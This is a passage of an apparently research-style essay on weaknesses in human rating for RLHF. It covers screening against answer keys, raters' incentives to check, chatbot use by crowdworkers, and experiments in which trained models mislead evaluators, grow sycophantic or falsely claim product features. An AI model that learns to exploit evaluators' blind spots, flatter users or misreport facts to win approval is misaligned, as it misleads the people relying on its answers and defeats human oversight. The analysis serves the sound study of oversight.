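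Vendors now screen on a much larger scale. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, a 2026 guide by Heymans, is the fullest recent account. It appears on the website of a recruiting software company that Heymans built, so Heymans has some interest in making the process look demanding. At Mercor, an AI program interviews candidates by video for about 20 minutes and a language model scores the transcript. Candidates then take tests in their own field, and vendors accept them only if their answers match the consensus of experts. Alignerr, a network of specialists, accepts about 3% of applicants. Once raters start work, roughly one task in five is a hidden question with a known answer, and vendors typically flag or remove people who score below 85% to 90% on these.

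Selecting raters for agreement with an answer key favors applicants who share the views of whoever wrote it, and the effect can be strong. Suppose applicants' leanings average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, so the pool has no shared error. The researchers who wrote the key have a mild error of 0.5, and they keep only applicants within 0.5 of their own position, which is about a third of the pool. The remaining raters' leanings average 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Before screening, the average of 100 raters would typically have been wrong by 0.1. Afterwards it is wrong by almost 0.5. The screening would still look successful to a manager checking agreement rates, because the remaining raters agree with one another far more than the original pool did.

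If the researchers had been right, the same procedure would have removed most of the personal bias and added no shared error. Screening is therefore only as good as the answer key. It works well for obvious carelessness, because someone who clicks at random will fail against almost any key. On subtler questions, it selects raters who judge like the people who designed the test, so the raters' verdicts are no longer independent evidence.

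### What replacement punishes

Replacement depends on catching bad work, and hidden test questions catch it only roughly. If one task in five is a test, a rater has answered 20 test questions after 100 tasks. A rater who is right 90% of the time in the long run would score below 85% on those 20 about 13% of the time, while one who is right 80% of the time would score at least 85% about 41% of the time. More test answers would make the result more reliable, but vendors have little reason to wait for them. A former employee of the vendor Surge AI, whom Heymans cites, estimated that retraining and an appeals process cost $8 to $12 for each worker kept, while bringing in someone from the queue cost practically nothing.

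The larger problem is that a vendor can only test raters on questions it has already answered, and adding more test questions would not solve it. These questions are likely to be easier or more familiar than the ones on which a developer needs human judgment. A rater can score 95% on them and still believe a false citation in an unfamiliar area of law. If that mistake is common enough to have got into the answer key, replacing raters who fail the test removes the people who don't make it.

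The Gujarat regulator could check readings much more easily, because its engineers could return to the same chimney within days and measure again. The nearest equivalent for raters would be to have a tenancy lawyer with plenty of time recheck a random fifth of the answers about deposits, and to base raters' pay on the results. The scheme's accuracy would then be limited by the lawyer's, but that is a better limit than the majority opinion of other raters.

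### New raters, old model

When a bank gets a new examiner, it loses any understanding it had with the old one. Replacing a model's raters does not undo the model's adaptation to the old ones, because what it learned from them stays in the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Bringing in new raters works well if the model has learned the tastes of a few individuals, because the new raters would give it lower scores and reveal the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they label. But new raters don't help if the model has adapted to a weakness that they also have.

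Raters who had not helped train InstructGPT liked it about as much as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model had not just learned the preferences of the raters who trained it. The model was also plainly better than its predecessor in many ways, so the new raters had good reason to prefer it. But they would also have preferred it if some of its appeal had come from a weakness in judgment that both groups shared. This is a real possibility, since a trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment misled evaluators who were new to it.

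Asking raters to compare a model's answers makes its old habits harder to remove. Suppose training has taught a model to sound certain and cite a statute in every answer about tenancy law. New raters who compare two of its answers will see the habit in both, so their choice doesn't show whether the habit is good, and further training on that choice does not discourage it. To find out, the developer would have to include answers without the habit, perhaps from an older model or a person. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this, since most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet trained against a reward model. A developer can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only after someone notices a problem.

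### Can a better pool shrink the shared error?

The calculation with 100 raters keeps the shared error fixed at 0.5. A defender of human rating could fairly object that an error is shared only within some group. Tenancy lawyers will fall for a false statute less often than other people, and raters from different countries or professions may make different mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

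The best argument for choosing raters carefully is that combining groups reduces error when the groups make different mistakes. Suppose a developer draws equally on four groups, each of whose members share an error of typical size 0.5. If the four groups' errors are unrelated, the typical error of the combined average falls to 0.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 0.40. If the error comes from trusting a confident tone, and all four groups do so equally, it stays at 0.5. Groups that differ demographically can still make the same mistakes, just as the new partners in the European audits were different people but looked at nearly the same things.

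Expertise helped the state bank examiners somewhat, but their circumstances mattered more. State agencies that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced staff, gave ratings closer to the stricter federal ones. A fall of one standard deviation in training spending widened the gap between state and federal ratings by only about 10%, while a similar rise in local unemployment widened it by about 50%.

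A mixed pool also needs a way of combining verdicts that preserves differences between raters. If 30 of 100 raters are lawyers who spot the false statute and the other 70 are impressed by it, Answer B still wins by majority vote. The developer would have to ask the lawyers alone, give them more weight, or treat the split as a reason to investigate. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest that when a text especially affects a minority group, that group's preferences might deserve extra weight. But to save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so they could not detect disagreement on those. The bank examiners' experience favours assigning different overseers to the same case rather than rotating them, as ratings were stricter when both agencies were involved throughout.

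Screening for agreement works against having a diverse pool of raters, because a lawyer among generalists looks like an outlier. Diversity also helps less when raters use the same AI tool. Heymans cites a study from the Swiss university EPFL which estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model to do it. Raters who rely on the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes, however different their backgrounds.

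Giving raters better tools and time to use them may help more than finding better raters. The engineers in Gujarat had instruments and visited the plants, so they did not need to be wiser than the auditors. A rater with no legal training can find the error in Answer B if they have the statute and paid time to read it, while a tenancy lawyer who doesn't remember the statute and has five minutes for the task may well miss it.

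## When checking costs more than trusting the model's own account

A rater who could find the false statute in Answer B may still decide not to look for it. Looking takes minutes that the vendor may not pay for, and the answer comes with an explanation that is probably right. Nobody has offered her anything for a lenient verdict, and she may know that the explanation could be wrong. Economists have a model of regulators in a similar position.

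### Soft capture

Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, start from Laffont and Tirole's model, in which only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but put a government in place of Congress. The regulator can investigate, at a cost, and produce a fairly accurate report. The firm can produce a less accurate report for nothing. The government sees whether the regulator submits a report, but not how good it is or who produced it. The order of moves is as follows:

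1. The firm learns its costs.
2. The government offers the regulator a payment for submitting a report.
3. The firm can give its own report to the regulator, who either passes it on or investigates.
4. The government reads what the regulator submits and offers the firm terms, which the firm accepts or refuses.

Suppose the payment just covers the cost of an investigation. A regulator who forwards the firm's report instead of investigating then keeps the whole payment. A low-cost firm also gains, because a less accurate report leaves the government less sure of the firm's costs, and the firm gets better terms. Each side acts in its own interest without a promise or favour, so there is no bargain to break, as there would be with a bribe. In *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* (2012), Agrell and Gautier describe the firm's information as coming with "no strings attached".

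In equilibrium, the government expects the regulator to pass on the firm's report, so it gives the report less weight. But it still has to pay for an investigation that never happens. If it paid less, the regulator would have no reason to investigate, and the firm would supply nothing because it would have no investigation to prevent. Accepting this may be the government's best option if the firm's report is accurate enough and getting the regulator to actually investigate would cost too much.

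One of Agrell and Gautier's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety in the United States. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered doubled to 115 million, while its staff shrank from 2,300 to 2,100. It came to rely on standards written by trade and professional associations. For a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, it accepted an estimate from industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. Firms spent between $228 million and $278 million. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since an agency that short of staff may have had no real choice.

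Agrell and Gautier looked for an alternative because they doubted the usual explanations. In the journal version of their paper (2017), they call the evidence for bribery and revolving doors "scarce and inconclusive". After the studies of patent examiners and credit-rating analysts, the evidence for revolving doors is no longer scarce, but "inconclusive" is still the fairer word because Kempf's results point the other way. There is even less evidence for soft capture.

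### What a check is worth to a rater

An AI model's explanation can play the part of the firm's report. It costs the rater nothing, it arrives with the answer, and it is often less reliable than a proper check. A rater who cares only about her earnings will check when

v × (p1 − p2) > c

where v is the extra pay for a correct verdict, p1 is her chance of being right if she checks, p2 is her chance of being right if she accepts the explanation, and c is the cost of her time.

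Suppose v is $1.50, the premium for a correct verdict in part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, and the rater is right 90% of the time if she checks and 70% if she doesn't. Checking then earns her an extra 30 cents on average. At $15 an hour, that pays for 1.2 minutes of her time. If she needs five minutes to find and read the statute, checking costs her $1.25, about four times what it earns her.

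The table keeps p1 at 90% and varies how often the explanation is right.

| Right without checking | Value of a check | Time this pays for | Bonus needed for a five-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 cents | 72 seconds | $6.25 |
| 80% | 15 cents | 36 seconds | $12.50 |
| 85% | 7.5 cents | 18 seconds | $25.00 |

As the model's explanations improve, raters have less reason to check them, so the errors that remain are more likely to get through. Agrell and Gautier's regulator likewise has less reason to investigate as the firm's report improves. To induce an investigation, the government must offer a reward for accuracy at least equal to the investigation's cost divided by the gain in accuracy, and this minimum grows without limit as the firm's report approaches the regulator's in quality.

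In the regulatory capture model, the reward for investigating has to be larger still, because a regulator who is going to investigate becomes worth bribing. Raters lack the career incentive, so a developer has no bribe to outbid and can pay somewhat less for checking. But the rater still has to decide whether to spend five minutes checking a statute.

For raters on an hourly wage, the cost of checking, c, is small until the time allowance runs out, because the vendor is paying for those minutes anyway. After that, checking is unpaid. The developer and vendor therefore control both the reward for checking and much of its cost. If the developer wants accurate ratings, it bears the loss when raters don't check. But if it shows the ratings to outsiders as evidence that its model is safe, the outsiders are in the position of Agrell and Gautier's government. They can see that people rated the model,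 but not whether those people checked anything.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest experimental support. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the right one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong one time in five. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions when the mazes were larger, which made the suggestions harder to check. In one study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents.

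Making the check easier also worked. When the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall. Drawing that route on a hard maze reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted, while describing it in words made little difference. When the researchers also coloured the route blue from the wall onwards, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. A false legal citation is harder to expose because it contains no such visible error.

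### Handing the task to a chatbot

A rater can save even more time by asking another AI model for the verdict. Most of the evidence on this is about crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms, rather than the raters that vendors employ.

The EPFL estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract, which should have taken about four minutes, and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries. They had only 46 summaries, so the true figure could easily have been 20% or 60%. A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found around 30% for the same kind of task on Prolific,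 a platform popular with researchers. Asking people not to use a language model, and showing them the text as an image they couldn't copy, reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 people who left unmistakable traces of a chatbot, only 11 admitted to using one.

These figures are from 2023, and newer ones vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin offered people $1.25 in the summer of 2025 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They detected language model use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They inferred this mainly from copying and pasting, without independent proof, but detection errors can hardly explain so large a gap. Both platforms had the same task and pay, so the gap must come from the workers. Those on Mechanical Turk may value their time differently or worry less about getting caught.

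*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific. Keystroke records from 928 participants between May and July 2025 suggested that about 9% had used AI or otherwise outsourced their answers, despite measures to deter them. These participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a bonus for accuracy would have rewarded them for cheating.

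Fully automated responses may be easier to catch. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study by Prolific's own staff in which the company's checker identified all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. But most of the detection methods look for pasted or machine-written text, so they have nothing to detect when a person reads two answers, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks on its choice.

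It seems likely that some of this has already affected the evaluation of AI models. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate the outputs of models, and 44 had noticed language model use in their data. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

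There is little direct evidence about raters at the large vendors. According to Tangermann's *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. She did not say how many. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, but a rater can spend the expected time on a task and still use a chatbot's verdict.

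### More accurate or more deferential?

Developers can also give raters AI help openly, and the results depend on the kind of help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that could search the web. It was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual participants working without it were right 75.1% of the time, so p1 was lower than p2 on average. A participant paid only for accuracy should have copied the fact-checker, even if doing the research had taken no time or effort.

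The fact-checker correctly judged 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least confident about, while unaided participants in the main round of tests correctly judged 69.3%. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help on these sentences. Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unaided participants where it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

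Perhaps the quotations made checking easier, while the verdict gave people something to use instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of the second effect, saying that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

In a later round, the participants had more practice and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult ones, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate.

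*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, people answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% when shown the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%. With this help, people improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but showed no statistically significant improvement on those it had got wrong. The help mostly led people to adopt the model's correct answers and did little to make them better at catching its mistakes.

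An experiment at MIT complicates the idea that people defer to save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community discussions, mainly about COVID-19 vaccination, by theme. When people worked without suggestions, the majority verdict included only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see its suggestions, it included 81% to 87%. The suggestions didn't make them faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per item instead of 54, although part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

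If these people saved anything, it was mental effort, not time. Alternatively, the suggestions may have changed which labels seemed right to them, and the formula would then leave out something important. They said they felt more confident with the suggestions. Because the task was subjective, there is no way to say which labels were better.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A developer could make the same mistake in good faith by giving raters AI suggestions to help them and then reporting how often they agreed with the AI.

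### Getting raters to check

A developer could raise v by paying more for correct verdicts, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes, but only if someone knows which verdicts are correct. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which models a developer's contract with its raters, points out that a comparison between two answers typically has no "true label", because people can legitimately prefer different ones. Developers can't judge a rater by the finished model's performance instead, because that is known only later and reflects the work of many raters. Paying a bonus for agreeing with the majority would reward raters for all consulting the same chatbot.

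*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes measuring how much information a worker's answers contain beyond what a language model could have supplied. A developer that based bonuses on this measure would no longer reward copying. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but it can't yet reliably distinguish cheating from sensible use of an AI tool.

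A trial now under way should show how much pay matters. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to give about 3,000 people on Prolific a set of tasks that includes data labelling. They vary the basic pay, the accuracy bonus, the technical barriers to using AI and the penalties for using it. The trial is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

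A developer could instead pay raters for more time. Five paid minutes cost $1.25, whereas a $6.25 bonus for each correct answer costs $5.63 per answer on average if the rater is right 90% of the time. But paying for time alone recreates the flat payment in Agrell and Gautier's model, where the regulator keeps the money meant for an investigation. A rater who gets five paid minutes can likewise accept the explanation at once and rest for the remainder. Paid time probably works only with something like the surprise back-checks in Gujarat.

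Making checks faster looks more promising. If a link to the relevant section of the statute cuts the check from five minutes to one, the check costs the rater 25 cents and earns her 30, so she will check even with the original bonus of $1.50. Xu and colleagues reduced the work by splitting questions into parts and asking people mainly about the parts the AI was unsure of. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and 10 points for factual questions that required a web search, but did not raise it on three tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts were about the topic of a conversation and not about whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

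A rater who checks quotations picked by the model under review is still relying on the firm's report. In the deposit example, the model could quote the irrelevant statute word for word. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that their quotations came from the web pages, but warned participants that the evidence might still be insufficient or irrelevant. A separate search tool, or a tenancy lawyer who selects the right passage once for hundreds of similar questions, would give the rater a more independent check.

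Developers can save money by sending people only the doubtful cases. When Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 difficult sentences along with quotations, and left the rest to the fact-checker, overall accuracy was 91.3%, against 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. This approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and sending its doubtful cases to unaided people raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

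## How training on approval can mislead raters who have nothing to gain

Time, tools and pay affect how many errors a rater misses in a given set of answers, but training also changes the answers. Each round makes the model's output more like the answers that raters approved before. If some of those were approved only because they looked right, later answers will look right more often, whether or not they are. This can happen even if the model has no motive and nobody pays the rater.

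### How a slight preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper treats training as reweighting the answers a model already gives. In its idealised form, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the chances so they add up to 1. The score comes from the reward model, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

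In the deposit example, with only two possible answers, this gives:

new share of Answer B = s × e^(β × g) / (s × e^(β × g) + 1 − s)

Suppose that before training the model writes the confident, wrong Answer B 30% of the time (s = 0.3), and that raters who compare it with the careful Answer A pick B 62% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly will score B higher than A by 0.5 (g = 0.5).

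| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers like B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

Training turns a modest preference among raters into near-certainty in the model. The formula has no term for the truth, so this amplification can also work in the public's favour. If raters had preferred A by the same margin, the strongest training in the table would have cut B's share from 30% to under 1%.

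How often the model makes the mistake before training also matters. A model that wrote Answer B 0.1% of the time would write it about 5% of the time under the strongest training.

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks. They tested the direction of the effect on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions, and correction scored higher on most of the rest. When they kept only the highest-scoring of several new answers, the model agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others.

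### Evaluators with money on the right answer

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the most direct test of whether this process can mislead people with no reason to be lenient. Their evaluators had no career tie to an AI developer and earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a long passage, a question about it and two possible answers. A model had picked one answer and argued for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage as they did so. For the programming task, 10 computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run their own tests. For verdicts given with full confidence, they earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect.

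Wen and colleagues originally hired 45 people for the first task and 20 for the second, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model in a practice round. They sampled 250 questions for each task and had the remaining evaluators judge the model's outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Nobody judged the same question twice.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgments in an earlier experiment. The other learned from a reward model based on votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

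| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier experiment | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators of the first reading model ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

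The evaluators' effort did not drop after the model was trained. On the reading task they used their full three minutes before and after training. On the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators made more errors after training (71% and 76% in the two reading versions, and 90% in programming), so the result did not come from a few gullible people. With only ten students, however, the programming comparison barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

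In the reading task, the training signal came from people other than the evaluators, who had not seen the model before judging it, like raters a developer has just rotated in. Whatever weakness the model had learned to exploit must therefore have been common to both groups. Shared working conditions, such as a three-minute limit, can also produce shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that a bias arising from the conditions under which people rate may be correlated across raters, in which case checking whether they agree will not remove it.

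The programming evaluators were less like a fresh pool, because Wen and colleagues modeled the programming reward on how their evaluators checked programs in a pilot study. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the model's arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. This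 suggests that what training rewarded, rather than training itself, was the main reason evaluators had been misled.

The experiment used small 2023-era models, with about seven billion parameters each, and it did not compare evaluators of different ability or give anyone more time. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make may be harder to find, and the experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

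### Could the model have known the answer?

A more serious problem is that much of the result may come from major bugs, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They had planned to build on the experiment, and reached this conclusion after reading its code and rerunning part of it.

During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), though the average passage had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the questions, and it judged that in 86% to 89% of cases they did not. The reward model received none of the passage. The AI model could therefore rarely learn which answer was right, and the reward model could not check. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training, the resulting models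 each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the Chatbot Arena version by giving the full passage to both the AI model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original model's had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So missing information explains much of the problem, but the choice of model or the wording of its instructions must also have mattered.

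The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps. They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would have accepted the improved model's remaining wrong answers. They also did not retrain the other reading version, though it had the same flaw. Their case against the programming result is weaker. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect.

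Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that real evaluators with limited time can't check a long article either, and that common training software often shortens texts. The critics answer that Wen and colleagues never mentioned these choices in the paper and presented the set-up as standard practice. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that researchers have cited the experiment in later papers as a natural example of misalignment, apparently because they accepted the paper's description of it.

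The critics have the stronger argument. A rise of 24 percentage points in the false positive rate is not a fair estimate of what ordinary training does to a model on a reading task. But the finding about human evaluators still holds. They had the whole passage and money at stake, yet they accepted more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded convincing arguments. The critique changes the explanation of when training produces such a model. In the reading task, the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could never check it. When both obstacles were removed, training made the model more accurate.

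Commercial raters who can't check an answer are in the same position as the reward model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback, the best known being OpenAI's sycophantic update. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the feedback.

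In another experiment, described in *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant in a simulated shop a table of product features that the customer could not see. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training on customer satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When the table did not include this information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

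Lack of information can't explain the first of these increases. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the assistant took to be true from the probabilities it gave to different answers, and found that its commitment to reporting the facts had declined more than its grasp of them. However, the customers were played by another language model, and the assistants were again small. These customers also gave their verdict before finding out what they had bought so, as in the reading task, whoever approved the answer couldn't check it.

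### Do people prefer flattery to accuracy?

How far training on approval drifts from correctness depends on how often the answer raters approve of is not the correct one. One common explanation of sycophancy is that raters like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three large collections of human comparisons, using an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

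| Who chose between the answers | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. The groups differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena users favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points and crowdworkers by 3.4, while the annotators in five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one. When more was at stake for the user, the overall preference for agreement grew among Chatbot Arena users but shrank among crowdworkers.

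It is fairly good news that paid raters don't seem to prefer flattery in general, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of raters affect the result. But small gaps in raters' preferences can matter after strong training. Leaving out ties, the crowdworkers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, not far below the 62% in the deposit example. The comparison is rough, because the more agreeable answer was often the right one and may have been better in other ways.

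A rater might also approve of a mistake because he or she shares it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this problem is worst when the person who writes a question also rates the answers, because someone who asks about a false belief will often hold it, while a separate rater may not. If they are right, a contractor who rates answers to strangers' questions has an advantage over a user who clicks a thumbs-up button, for reasons unrelated to careers. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture yet.

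Studies of users give more cause for concern. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), participants trusted the sycophantic answers more than the balanced ones, though both seemed equally neutral to them. If people don't notice that an answer is flattering, telling them to ignore flattery will not help much. But some of these participants were discussing conflicts from their own lives, and an answer that flatters a stranger influences a rater less.

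In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement and two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In two studies with about 400 people, participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the baseline.

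But making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not raise its ratings. People seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed being flattered. They were discussing policy opinions or getting advice on emails, and the accuracy figures come from a separate test, so the result doesn't show that they would have preferred a wrong answer to a right one if they had known which was which.

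*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) supports a similar distinction, finding that people associated an AI model's excitement, but not its obsequiousness, with other good qualities. Confidence may be a bigger problem than flattery for someone judging answers to other people's questions, because it works on any reader, not just the user who asked. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on overconfident models in other languages as well as in English.

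### Newer ways of training

Developers increasingly use AI judges in place of human raters. AI judges don't get impatient, but developers must still decide what they should reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, then trained a small model against scoring criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by a modest amount, about 3 percentage points, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. An AI judge given such criteria resembles a conscientious rater whom staff have told to reward warmth.

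Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a developer needs to recognise agreement even when it is only implied, and to know which beliefs are false. It is hard to know which beliefs are false in the same cases where raters go wrong.

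*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that having a model reason step by step before it answers reduces sycophancy, particularly where the model would have answered correctly without pressure from the user, but can mask some of the sycophancy that remains. A well-reasoned defence of a wrong answer may mislead a rater more than a bare assertion would.

Some sycophancy appears only after the rating is over. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. A contractor who judges answers without such profiles would never see this increase, however careful or well paid.

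### When errors come to light

The best reason for optimism is that training on approval goes wrong only where approval differs from correctness, and in some fields developers can keep the two aligned, for example by running programs through thorough tests. In Wen and colleagues' comparison run, rewarding true correctness made the models more accurate and avoided most of the increase in accepted errors. Rewarding only the final answer can still let faulty reasoning through. *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models on questions with known answers, used a grader with more context and found that 8.9% of about 230,000 responses reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

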